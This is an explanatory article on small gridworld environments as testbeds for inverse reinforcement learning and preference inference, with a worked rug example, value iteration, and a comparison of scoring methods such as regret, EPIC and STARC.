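# Small exactly solvable grid environments as tests for reward-learning and preference-inference methods

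## What a small solvable grid is and why reward inference is tried there first

Reward inference means estimating what a person wants from what the person does. A method takes in demonstrations, choices between options or other behaviour and produces a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or step, with higher numbers for those the person prefers. Inferring rewards from demonstrations is usually called inverse reinforcement learning, because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward and looks for good behaviour.

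Researchers often test a new reward-inference method in a grid environment before trying it on a robot or with real people. In a grid environment, an agent moves one cell at a time among a finite number of states. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data* (2017) called grid environments "a well-known problem type" of the field and cited examples going back to 2000. If the grid is small enough, a computer can work out the best behaviour exactly. The designer also wrote the reward, so they know what the method should find.

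### The parts of a grid environment

A grid is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions taken one after another. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) defines this process by its states, actions, transition probabilities, reward function and discount factor. A state describes the present fully enough that knowing the past would not improve predictions of the future. In the simplest grid, the state is the agent's cell, and the actions are moves up, down, left and right. For each state and action, the transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state. The grid is deterministic if each action in a given state always leads to the same next state. The reward is the number the agent receives at each step.

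An agent often has to pay for several steps before it reaches anything worth having, so a single reward is a poor guide to a good move. What matters is the return, the total reward over an episode, which is one run from start to finish:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards; with γ = 1 the return is a plain sum. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state. An optimal policy is easy to find exactly when the problem is tabular, meaning small enough to store a separate value for every state and action. A grid with nine cells and four actions needs a table of 36 entries.

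### A rug between the start and the exit

One example is a deterministic grid with three rows and three columns. The agent starts in the bottom left cell, the exit is the bottom right cell, and a rug covers the cell between them. A move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it was. Every move subtracts 1 from the total reward, reaching the exit adds 10 and ends the episode, and each step onto the rug adds w, a number that differs between users. There is no discounting.

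The direct route takes two moves and crosses the rug, so it returns 10 − 2 + w = 8 + w. The detour (up, right, right, down) takes four moves and avoids the rug, so it returns 10 − 4 = 6. The two returns are equal when w = −2.

| | Return | User A (w = 0) | User B (w = −5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 8 + w | 8 | 3 |
| Detour | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Best route | changes at w = −2 | direct | detour |

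The agent could also wander, but for any w at or below zero no other path beats the better of these two. (With w above 2 it would gain by stepping on and off the rug for ever, which is why the example stays clear of large positive values.)

The number w is a feature weight, which measures how much a user values one property of a state. Larger grids have more feature weights. In the grids of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, each cell has several yes-or-no features, which one can picture as kinds of terrain, and the reward for entering a cell is the weighted sum of its features plus a fixed amount per step. Users A and B each stand for a user type, a group of simulated users who share the same feature weights. A simulated user is a program that stands in for a person and produces demonstrations or choices from the true reward, which the designer gave the program and hid from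 the learner. In this example, the learner is given the map, the penalty for a move and the reward at the exit. It has to estimate w to complete the inferred reward.

### From a choice back to a reward

Suppose the learner shows the user both routes and asks which is better. A user who never erred would always name the route with the higher return, so the answer would give the learner a single inequality. An answer of "direct" means that w is at least −2, and an answer of "detour" means that w is at most −2. User A would answer "direct" whether w was −1.9 or 0.

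People do err, and most methods assume that they err in a particular way. Under the Boltzmann choice rule a user picks better options more often, with probability rising exponentially in their return. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability of an option as exp(β × its return), divided by the sum of the same expression over all the options on offer. The parameter β measures how rational the user is. At β = 0 the user picks blindly, and as β grows the user approaches the one who never errs. For two routes and β = 1 the rule reduces to

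P(first over second) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(return of first − return of second))).

In the rug example, the difference between the direct route and the detour is (8 + w) − 6 = 2 + w. User A therefore prefers the direct route with probability 0.88, user B with probability 0.05, and a user with w = −2 with probability 0.5.

The learner uses the rule in reverse, to infer the user's weight from the user's choices. Suppose it knows that the user is either A or B and initially gives each a probability of 0.50. User A takes the detour with probability 0.12 and user B with probability 0.95, so a detour is about eight times as likely from user B. After one detour, Bayes' rule raises the probability of user B to 0.89, and a second raises it to 0.98. If w could be any number, the learner would estimate it from how often the user takes each route. A user who takes the direct route 73 times in 100 most probably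 has w close to −1. The user's errors make this estimate possible, because the choices of a user who made none would show only whether w is above or below −2. However, the estimate assumes β = 1, and a user with w = 0 and β = 0.5 would produce the same 73 in 100.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) derives this rule by assuming that the user adds random noise, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the value of each option and then picks the highest. The rule also fits an axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce, which says that the odds between two options do not depend on what other options are available. Jeon and colleagues also derive it by assuming that the user settles for an average return within some margin of the best, where a wider margin corresponds to a lower β.

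Bobu (2020), in *LESS is More*, objected that the rule comes from econometrics, where people choose among a few discrete options, whereas human movements lie in a continuous space where many are nearly identical. Bobu's alternative takes the distances between trajectories into account, so that similar ones affect the decision together. The objection matters little for a choice between two plainly different routes round a rug, but a good deal more for a robot arm. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) still uses the rule but notes that it describes a failure to optimise rather than learning. To represent a user who is still learning what is good, the paper also has to assume that the user's estimate of the reward approaches the truth over time.

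Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice too, even though nobody hands the demonstrator two options. The implicit options are all the paths the user could have taken. They illustrate this with a grid that contains a rug. Comparing two paths that both reach the goal gives the learner information about the rug but not about the goal, just as the exit's 10 cancels out of the difference 2 + w above. A demonstration on the same grid also rules out rewards under which the goal is bad, because some of the paths the user didn't take never reach it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) uses another version, in which the user chooses an action separately in every state and the probability of the demonstration is the product of the probabilities of its actions. The two versions agree in the rug example if the user can take only the direct route or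 the detour, but they don't agree in general.

### The first grids

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell presented early algorithms for the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They saw degeneracy as the key difficulty, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes all policies equally good, so it explains any behaviour, as Jordan Alexander pointed out in 2018 in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Ng and Russell therefore preferred the reward that most separates the observed policy from the alternatives, which turns the problem into a linear program that a computer can solve efficiently.

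The test problems were simple, some finite and some continuous. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments* by Shaz-5, a programmer who re-implemented the finite one, it was a 5×5 grid. The agent started at the lower left and headed for the upper right, but 30% of the time it moved in a random direction. The goal was to recover the reward from the policy and the transitions.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how many demonstrations a learner needs to perform as well as the expert. They did not require the learner to find the expert's reward, and they say their algorithm may never do so. Their grid had 128×128 cells, grouped into 64 square blocks, only a few of which carried a positive reward. Despite the grid's size, an exact solver computed the best policy for every reward the algorithm proposed. The learner came close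 to the expert's performance with a few sampled trajectories, while methods that copied the expert's actions needed far more.

The third of the well-known early papers, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), modelled the roads around Pittsburgh rather than a grid. It treated them as a deterministic decision process with more than 300,000 states, one per road segment, and fitted the model to the recorded trips of 25 taxi drivers. The paper is relevant here because of its choice rule. Many probability distributions over paths reproduce the features of the demonstrated routes, and the paper chooses the one that adds no further assumptions. In a deterministic world, that distribution is the Boltzmann rule applied to whole paths. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) described a later form of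 the approach as the most popular formulation in the field.

### Why the small grid comes first

The main reason to start with a small grid is that the true reward is known. Abbeel and Ng wrote the reward for their grid, so they could plot the learner's performance as a fraction of the expert's. In their second experiment, one of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including "nice" and "nasty" (hit as many cars as possible). The learner picked up every style, judging by the videos, how often it collided, and how much time it spent in each lane or off the road. But nobody had specified a true reward for the driving, so they could not score the learner against one. Ziebart and colleagues also had no true reward for the taxi data. Their model's predicted routes overlapped with the drivers' actual routes for 78.8% of the distance, against 77.3% for a rival model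 that chose action by action. That is evidence of better prediction, but it does not show whether the inferred reward weights are the drivers' own.

When the true reward is known, a researcher can check the inferred reward weights against it directly. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, revived Ng and Russell's method on a 16×16 grid. The inferred reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (1 would mean the two were proportional), and the best action was the same under both rewards in 94% of cells. Measuring regret also requires a true reward, because regret is the difference between the returns of the best policy and the learned policy under that reward.

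Small runs are also fast. The method of Zhu and colleagues took 1.65 seconds on one desktop processor, so a researcher could repeat the experiment a thousand times in under half an hour, each time with a new seed, the number that fixes a program's random draws. Repetition matters because a single layout may happen to suit a method. Abbeel and Ng averaged over 40 runs in one grid experiment and 20 in another. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws a fresh random reward for every cell of its 8×8 and 10×10 grids.

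The remaining reason is that one can trace a failure to its cause. If a method sends user B across the rug, either it estimated w above −2 or the planner made a mistake with a correct estimate, and printing a few numbers shows which. Ziebart and colleagues used a diagram even smaller than the rug grid in this way. Three routes of equal reward lead from one point to another, and two of them share their first stretch before splitting. A rule that assigns probabilities to whole paths gives each route one third. A rule that chooses action by action splits evenly at each fork, so the separate route gets one half and the other two get a quarter each. Under this second rule, the probabilities change on the return trip, though the roads are the same. The taxi results alone could hardly have located that fault, and designers have since built suites of small tasks to expose one fault at a time.

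### Slips

The rug grid is deterministic, but some grids used in research are not. The grids of 2000 and 2004 sent the agent in a random direction on some moves, and those of Zhu and colleagues and of *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* do so with a chance of one in ten. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* (2024) has a grid much like the running example, with a start at the bottom left, a small penalty per move and a reward of 10 for the goal, but the agent slips 20% of the time. In the 10×10 grid of *Behavior Pattern Recognition using A New Representation Model* (2013), the intended move succeeds with probability 0.65. Deterministic grids also remain in use. *Gridworld navigation*, part of the documentation for the current software package econirl, describes a 64-cell grid in which every move succeeds.

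When moves can slip, the cells a user visits don't always show what the user intended. Suppose the rug grid followed the slipping rule that Bista gives as an example, in which a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and veers to each side with probability 0.1. User B, taking the detour, would risk slipping onto the rug at the first and third moves, and would land on it in about one run in five. A learner that saw only the cells visited, and treated them all as intended, would conclude that user B minds the rug less than they really do. To avoid this mistake, the learner has to know the chance of a slip and take into account the actions the user chose. In the deterministic grid every step onto the rug is deliberate, so a learner cannot make this mistake there and the grid cannot test for it.

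## Solving the grid exactly and scoring what was learned

Value iteration is the standard way to solve a tabular problem exactly. It computes the value of each state, which is the highest return the agent can still obtain from there. A program sets every value to 0 and then sweeps over the states repeatedly, each time replacing the value of each state s by

V(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + γV(s′)]

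where r(s, a) is the reward for action a, s′ is the cell it leads to, and V(s′) comes from the previous sweep. If moves can slip, the bracket becomes an average over the possible next cells. When a sweep changes nothing, the values are exact, and any action that attains the maximum is optimal.

For user B, whose weight for the rug is −5, an ordinary move earns −1, a move onto the rug earns −6, and a move into the exit earns 9. The episode ends at the exit, so the exit's value stays at 0.

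| After sweep | Start | Cell above start | Centre | Cell above exit | Rug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | −2 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |

Correct values spread back from the exit by one move per sweep. After two sweeps the start is worth 3, because the calculation has only reached the direct route. The detour takes four moves, so it raises the start's value to 6 at the fourth sweep. A fifth sweep changes no values. From the start, going up is worth 6 and going right is worth 3, so the best policy for user B goes up.

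### What an exact solution supplies

The exact solution supplies demonstrations without mistakes, and the whole policy rather than a sample of its behavior. If a method fails on the exact policy, more data will not fix it. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) compares learning from the exact policy with learning from samples, on a 5×5 grid where the hidden reward switched five times within 50 steps. The simulated user applied the Boltzmann rule to each action separately. Soft value iteration, which replaces the maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, gives the action probabilities exactly. With these probabilities, the method found all five switches for each of ten random rewards. It needed 8 million sampled trajectories to do as well. With 1 million it found 3.5 switches on average, and with 200,000 it found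 1.1.

A similar equation evaluates any policy, with the maximum replaced by an average weighted by the policy's action probabilities. In the rug grid this gives eight linear equations, one for each cell except the exit. For an agent that picks each of the four moves with equal probability, they give an average of 22.5 moves and 1.875 steps onto the rug per episode (bumping into the wall while on the rug does not count as a step onto it). The agent's expected return for user B is therefore 10 − 22.5 − 5 × 1.875, or about −21.9, calculated without simulating any episodes. Measures of a tabular problem's difficulty also start from exact values of this kind.

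Exact solutions also separate errors in the reward from errors in planning. The common way to test an inferred reward is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method and objects that a good reward can fail the test because the training algorithm didn't find the best policy. An exact solver removes that problem, but a bad reward can still pass. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, and the learner infers the order A, C, B. The agent still goes to A, so the mistake stays hidden until A is out of reach and the agent goes to C. Solving the test grid exactly doesn't expose this mistake, because the agent's behaviour there is optimal.

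### Where exactness ends

The rug grid needs only one state per cell, because the rug doesn't move. If the agent can collect objects, the state must also record which of them remain, and each object doubles the number of states. A 5×5 grid with 7 objects has up to 25 × 2⁷ = 3,200 states, and one with 20 objects has up to about 26 million. One computer can sweep over 26 million states, but with 40 objects there would be about 27 trillion. Many inference methods also solve the grid again for each candidate reward, so they can handle far fewer states than a single run of value iteration can.

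Continuous tasks have no list of states to sweep over. Tang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested *SUAF*, a method for reusing what an agent has learned when the reward changes, on both enumerable and continuous tasks. In three enumerable environments, including an ordinary grid and a taxi task with a passenger to pick up and deliver, they computed the best possible return by dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes value iteration. They could not do this for simulated walking, navigation and manipulation, so they reported plain episode returns and success rates instead.

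### Regret, returns and agreement

Because the best return is known, regret can be computed by subtracting the learner's return from it. For user B, one learner infers w = −3 and takes the detour, while another infers w = −1 and crosses the rug. The detour has a regret of 0, and the crossing has a regret of 6 − 3 = 3. Other common scores rank these two learners differently or put a quite different gap between them.

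| Score under user B's true reward | Learner infers −3 | Learner infers −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0 | 3 |
| Percentage of attainable reward | 100% | 50% |
| Normalised return | 1 | 0.89 |
| Action agreement, by cell | 75% | 88% |
| EPIC distance between rewards | 0.08 | 0.17 |

The percentage of attainable reward divides the learned policy's return by the best return. Scores of this kind, which appear on a benchmark of biased demonstrators, are easy to read but depend on where the designer set the zero point of the reward scale. If the exit gave a reward of 20 instead of 10, the crossing would return 13 against 16 for the detour and score 81%, although the mistake and its regret would be the same.

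Normalised return avoids this by setting the random policy's score to 0 and the optimal policy's to 1. Changing the exit reward to 20 would leave it unchanged. But the random policy does so badly in the rug grid that almost any policy that heads for the exit scores well, and a learner that gets the only interesting decision wrong still scores 0.89.

Tang and colleagues instead set zero at the return of the policy that produced the training data, so a negative score means that learning made performance worse. On the taxi task, one of the rival methods scored −0.23 on the rewards it had trained for.

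*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) divides regret by the gap between the best and worst possible returns. This gap is a natural measure of how much the agent's behaviour could affect the return, but it needs discounting or a limit on the number of steps. In the rug grid as it stands, an agent could bump into the wall for ever, so the worst return has no lower bound.

Action agreement is the share of cells in which the learned policy and the optimal policy choose the same action. In the table, it ranks a worse policy above a better one. The learner that infers −1 differs from user B in only one of the eight cells, but that cell is the start, and the whole loss comes from there. The learner that infers −3 makes no mistakes, but it differs in two cells, the top left and top middle. Going right and going down are equally good in both, and its planner broke the ties the other way.

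Open grids have many ties between equally good moves. In a 5×5 grid, 70 equally short paths connect one corner to the opposite one, since any order of four moves right and four moves up will do. Of the 24 cells other than the goal, 16 have two equally good moves. If two planners each break these ties by coin toss, they will agree in about two thirds of the cells, even though both are optimal.

Near-ties cause the same problem when a planner works from estimates. In *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a 5×5 corner-to-corner grid in which moves right and up each succeeded with a probability close to one half, and a failure ended the episode. They estimated the probabilities from samples, chose the action with the highest estimated value in each cell, and repeated this 500 times. The runs produced 465 different policies and 64 different sequences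 of moves from the start, and the most common sequence appeared in only 9.2% of runs. When the planner instead took the first action, in a fixed order, whose estimated value was within 0.02 of the best, the runs produced 56 policies and 5 sequences, and one sequence appeared in 89% of runs. However, this rule may give up as much as 0.02 in estimated value at every step.

A fixed tie-breaking order makes runs repeatable but doesn't improve agreement as a score, because a learner that breaks ties in another order would still lose points. A better score counts an action as correct if it is any of the optimal actions under the true reward, which an exact solution lists. The learner that infers −3 then scores 100%. The other learner still scores 88%, because this score gives the start the same weight as any other cell, so regret should be reported too.

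### Distances between reward functions

Every score in the table except the last measures behaviour. The inferred reward can also be compared directly with the true one, as Zhu and colleagues did using cosine similarity. This is hard because very different rewards can lead to the same decisions. For example, doubling every reward changes no decision. Potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999, also leaves decisions unchanged. It assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′.

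If the rug has a potential of 5 and every other cell has 0, user B now earns −6 + 5 = −1 for stepping onto the rug, like any ordinary move, and 9 − 5 = 4 for stepping from the rug to the exit. The direct route still returns 3. Someone who looked at the reward for entering each cell would conclude that user B doesn't mind the rug, but the penalty has moved to the step off it.

EPIC, the distance that Gleave and colleagues proposed, removes such differences before it compares anything. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

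C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters are randomly drawn states and actions, and E averages over them. Any potential cancels out of this expression. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen distribution of transitions. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. The values in the table above follow from this formula if entering each cell gives a fixed reward and all nine cells are weighted equally.

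A small change in the inferred weight can make regret jump while barely changing the distance. A weight of −2.1 is at a distance of 0.118 from user B's reward and has no regret, while a weight of −1.9 is at a distance of 0.127 and has a regret of 3. Gleave and colleagues prove that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but their bound is loose. It multiplies the distance by the overall size of the reward, by 16/(1 − γ), and by a factor K that can reach 324 in a 3×3 grid with four actions if all transitions count equally. With γ = 0.99 and K = 324, the distance is multiplied by about 518,000 times the size of the reward.

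EPIC can detect differences between rewards that don't show up in behaviour in one grid. Gleave and colleagues show this with two rewards on a 3×3 grid, Path and Cliff. If moves never slip, both rewards have the same optimal policy, so the rollout method could fail to distinguish them, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.27. If moves can slip, the best policy for Cliff takes a penalty of 1 and follows the top row to avoid the risk of slipping into a cell with a penalty of 4.

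STARC, by Skalse and colleagues, is a family of distances tied to one environment. It also ignores any change that leaves the expected reward of every action the same, for example when a slippery move has two possible outcomes and some reward shifts from one to the other. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also bounds the worst-case regret from both sides. A small distance guarantees a small regret, and a large distance means that some policy change that looks acceptable under the inferred reward would greatly lower the true reward. EPIC has only an upper bound, and Skalse and colleagues object that this bound compares regret with the size of the reward rather than with what the agent could gain or lose. Gleave and colleagues had already explained that EPIC cannot have a lower bound because regret is always zero in an environment where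 actions have no effect, however wrong the reward. STARC avoids this problem by using the environment's transitions. It is therefore suited to testing whether a reward is good enough in a given grid, while EPIC was built for rewards that may have to work in grids not yet specified.

Skalse and colleagues compared the distances using 49,152 pairs of rewards on random problems with 32 states and 4 actions, small enough to solve. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. A third distance, from *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), reached 0.782. That paper proposed it because EPIC averages over impossible transitions, such as a jump from the start straight to the exit, where an inferred reward may be meaningless. Nearly all conceivable transitions in small deterministic grids are impossible. For example, the rug grid has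 9 × 4 × 9 = 324 combinations of cell, action and next cell, of which at most 36 can occur. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) studies this problem.

These distances can be computed exactly only in small problems. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distances by sampling. They estimated about 0.9 for two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is 0, and 1.7 for two opposite rewards. The estimates still put five rewards in the right order, but nobody could have recognised a perfect match from the number alone.

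Sampling can also miss the place where a reward is wrong. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage for a maze with a wall. It matched the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it was higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance was 0.017 when measured on a randomly moving agent's transitions, lower than for any of the rewards they had learned, yet policies trained on it performed very poorly. When they mixed in an expert's transitions, the distance rose to 0.397. A nine-cell grid is small enough to include every cell in the measurement.

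### What a detour leaves open

If user B never errs, the detour leaves every w up to −2 possible, and watching it a thousand times doesn't narrow that range. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) calls such a collection of candidates by its common name, the feasible set. Identifiability is the question of how small data can make this set. A reward is identifiable if only one candidate remains, apart from differences that never matter.

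A learner that settles on w = −3 has zero regret in the rug grid, as the table showed. If the centre cell is walled off, the only way round the rug leads through the top row and takes six moves, so it returns 10 − 6 = 4. The learner calculates that the direct route returns 8 − 3 = 5 and crosses the rug. For user B the crossing returns 3, so the regret is 1. The learner and the user are unchanged, but the best route now depends on whether w is above or below −4 instead of −2.

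More layouts narrow the set further. User B would still go round in the walled grid, so w is at most −4. In a larger grid where the shortest way round took eight moves, the detour would return 2 and user B would cross, so w is at least −6. Together these choices put w between −6 and −4. No other detour length would narrow that range, because every route between the same two cells has an even number of moves here. To narrow it, the designer would have to change the penalty for each move or let the user make errors.

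*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that what a learner can identify depends on the differences between paths that the layout allows, and that unlimited feedback in one layout may not be enough. It gives two grids with the same kinds of cell in different arrangements, one of which leaves strictly more rewards possible. A learner taught only in that less informative grid can fail in the other, while teaching in the more informative grid works for both.

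Users who follow the Boltzmann rule reveal more, and in the rug example their choices were enough to estimate w. But there w was the only unknown. If the learner has to infer a separate reward for every state and action, even perfect knowledge of the user's action probabilities π(a|s) leaves infinitely many answers. Shehab and colleagues use a formula that lists them. For a reward that stays the same over time it reads

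r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)]

where ν can be any function of the state. Each choice of ν gives a different reward and exactly the same behaviour, and the rewards differ from one another by potential shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the consequence: no amount of data from a single environment can decide among them. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the reward may also change freely wherever the user's policy never goes.

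One remedy is to assume that the reward depends only on the cell, as most grids do. The lecture note gives the condition under which this assumption determines the reward up to a constant. Whether the condition holds can depend on what happens when the agent moves into a wall, a detail that designers might give little thought. Suppose the grid is coloured like a chessboard and moves into the wall are forbidden, so that every move changes colour. With no discounting, adding 1 to the reward of every dark cell and subtracting 1 from every light one changes the total by the same amount on all routes from a given start to the exit, so no behaviour can reveal the change. If a move into the wall leaves the agent in place, as in the rug grid, the agent can stay on one colour for a step, and the change in the total can then differ between routes.

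The other remedy, suggested by the walled centre, is to observe the user in several environments. A review, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), cites a proof that if the environments' transitions differ enough (their transition matrices must be linearly independent), the inferred reward will transfer even where the learner has not fully identified it. This matters because a learner seldom needs the true reward itself. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which changes to a reward leave each kind of data the same, for demonstrations and for comparisons between trajectories, and which changes leave each later use of the reward unaffected. The ambiguity is harmless as long as every change that leaves the data the same also leaves the intended use unaffected.

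### Training a new agent on the inferred reward

Many methods train an agent while they infer the reward, and researchers often judge the method by that agent's score, which can be good even when the inferred reward is poor. In the maze experiments of Gleave and colleagues, the agent that one method trained during inference averaged −5.43 under the true reward, close to the −5.19 of an agent trained on the true reward. A new agent trained from scratch on the finished reward averaged −27.3. Researchers could have seen a warning of this in the finished reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, 0.572, but not in the first agent's score.

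*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) made this retraining the main test. One environment was a 20×20 grid split into an inside half and an outside half by a wall with a two-cell gap. The true reward favoured staying inside. A simulated user compared 2,500 pairs of short path fragments by the Boltzmann rule. The researchers fitted a neural network reward to the answers, and an agent learned from that reward while it was still being fitted. They then froze the reward and computed its soft-optimal policy, so that a bad result could not come from poor training.

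With a single reward network, some of the new policies did much better than their original agents, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The original agent had spent most of its time inside, so the network had little data from the outside half and sometimes gave cells there a higher reward than any cell inside. The original agent rarely went to those cells, but an exact solver considers every cell and goes straight to the one with the highest reward, which makes it a harsher test than further training would be. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, these false high rewards shrank and every new policy did at least as well as its original agent. The original agents had performed about the same with one network as with five, so scoring them alone would have missed the effect.

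In a simpler grid, with 10×10 cells and a reward of 10 in one corner, retraining went well however long the original agent had trained. The EPIC distance from the true reward still began to grow after 400,000 steps. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, longer training improved the original agents but made the retrained ones worse, a pattern that had not appeared in the small grid. McKinney and colleagues suspect that a tabular agent either finds the best policy for the current reward or explores too little and fails, so its performance would not decline gradually. They also warn that averaging networks may not solve the problem in larger tasks.

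Retraining in the same grid still cannot expose the learner that settled on −3, so the test has to use a changed grid. Shehab and colleagues inferred rewards from behaviour in an open 5×5 grid. The true reward combined the pull of a home cell and a water cell, with weights that drifted over time, and their method looked for the reward that fitted the behaviour with the fewest underlying features. They then computed the best policies for the inferred rewards in two altered versions of the grid, one with walls added and one with "sticky" cells that held the agent in place 80% of the time. They scored each policy by the probability it gave to the paths of an agent that was optimal for the true reward in the altered grid.

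| Policy used in the new grid | With walls | With sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Optimal for the reward Shehab and colleagues inferred | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Old policy, carried over unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Optimal for a rival's time-varying reward | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Optimal for a maximum entropy reward, fixed over time | −1.324 | −1.328 |

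The scores are log-likelihoods, so numbers closer to zero are better. The inferred reward closed 94% of the gap between the old policy and the best one in the walled grid and 73% in the sticky grid. In the walled grid, the rewards inferred by both competing methods led to worse policies than keeping the old one, as did the maximum entropy reward in the sticky grid. The comparison is not quite fair, because the maximum entropy method could not represent a reward that changes over time and the other competing method received far fewer demonstrations. Still, the usual argument for inferring a reward instead of copying behaviour is that the reward will carry over to new situations, and three of the four results from the competing methods were worse than copying the old policy.

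## Encoding the preferences of users and contexts in a grid

Users A and B differ in one number, w, and the learner is set up to infer w. Designers also encode preferences in grids in other ways, and the choice of encoding determines what a learner could find.

| Encoding | What the learner doesn't know | Distinct preferences | What the encoding assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal cell | Which cell the user is heading for | One per possible goal (8 in the rug grid) | Only the destination matters |
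| Feature weights | How much each feature is worth to the user | Unlimited | The features are known and their values add up |
| Weights over objectives | How the user divides priority among objectives | Unlimited (66 for three objectives in steps of 0.1) | Everyone wants more of every objective |
| Likes and dislikes | Which attributes the user likes or dislikes | 144 with four shapes, four colours, and one like and one dislike for each | All likes and dislikes are equally strong |
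| User identifier | The reward that goes with each name | One per user | A user's preferences stay the same |
| Latent user type | Who belongs to which type, and what each type wants | One per type | Users of one type want the same things |

Having many possible preferences doesn't make a test hard. In the rug grid, w can take any value, but users who never err and have w at or below zero behave in only two ways.

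### Goals, weights and objectives

When a preference is encoded as a hidden goal cell, a complete demonstration reveals the goal because it ends there, so the test is how early the learner can infer it. If there were no rug and the user took a shortest path, a first move up from the start would rule out only two of the eight possible goals, the other cells in the bottom row. This encoding represents users A and B identically, because both want the exit and differ only in how they get there.

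Feature weights can express that difference. A designer who gives each of three cell types one of five weights can represent 125 possible users. This assumes that values add up, so the weights can't represent someone who minds the first muddy footprint on the rug but not the second, unless the state also records whether the rug is already dirty.

A similar encoding gives each user non-negative weights that sum to 1, with one weight for each objective. The environment returns a separate reward for each objective, and the weights combine these rewards into a single number. Two users can therefore disagree about how much safety matters but not about whether it is good. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) instead allows weights to be positive or negative, so one user can seek what another avoids.

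The usual methods take these weights as an input. In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) instead trained a network to choose them in every state of a grid exploration task with three objectives: achievement, energy and safety. They rewarded the network only for keeping the agent alive. It learned to switch priorities, for example from collecting energy to collecting achievements once the agent could no longer recharge, and the agent survived better than with the fixed weights they tried. Although they were not inferring anyone's preferences, an agent like theirs would be a useful simulated user for testing methods that do, because a learner that assumes fixed weights would average the two phases and describe both incorrectly.

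### The PICK UP task

Users' likes and dislikes are encoded as feature weights of +1, 0 or −1. *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) uses these weights in a grid task called PICK UP, which tests whether a language model can infer a user's preferences from the objects the user collects.

Each task specifies a user and places seven random objects at random locations in a 5×5 grid. The user collects objects and then walks to a goal location. Every user likes exactly one shape and one colour, dislikes exactly one shape and one colour, and is neutral towards the rest. The learner isn't told how many shapes and colours each user likes or dislikes. Collecting an object earns +1 for each liked attribute and −1 for each disliked one, so an object with a liked shape and a disliked colour is worth 0. The paper's examples use four shapes and four colours, which make 16 kinds of object.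 For any one user, one kind is worth 2, four are worth 1, six are worth 0, four are worth −1 and one is worth −2.

A program turns the simulated user's preferences into a list of objects with positive value and a list with negative value. An A* planner, a standard shortest-path search algorithm, then collects everything on the positive list and avoids everything on the negative list, rather than maximising this reward by value iteration. Moves don't reduce the score, so the user will cross the whole grid for a single point. PICK UP users therefore never have to decide, as user B does, how long a detour is worth taking to avoid something unpleasant.

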